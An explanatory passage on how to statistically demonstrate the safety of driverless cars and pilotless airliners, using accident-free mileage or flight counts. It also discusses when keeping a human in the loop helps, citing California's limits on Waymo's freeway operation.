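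Reliability is easier to measure when failures are fairly common. If a machine completes n trips or miles with no accident, we can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below about 3/n. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, so we could show that a driverless car was better if it drove about 800,000 miles without one. In the ALPA figures, airliners had one accident for about every 629,000 successful flights. A pilotless airliner would need about 1.9 million flights without an accident to meet the same standard. That would take 100 aircraft, each making four flights a day, about 13 years. Simulators can test how it handles known emergencies much sooner, but they can't test unforeseen ones.

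The best reason to keep a person in the loop is to handle new situations, but this works only if that person has time to understand them and knows enough to help. An airliner's crew may have hours to deal with an ill passenger but only seconds to respond when the autopilot disconnects. Within one system, a designer can therefore have a machine guard against fast dangers and leave slower decisions to people. Regulators can also treat parts of a task separately, as California did when it stopped Waymo's driverless cars from using freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets.
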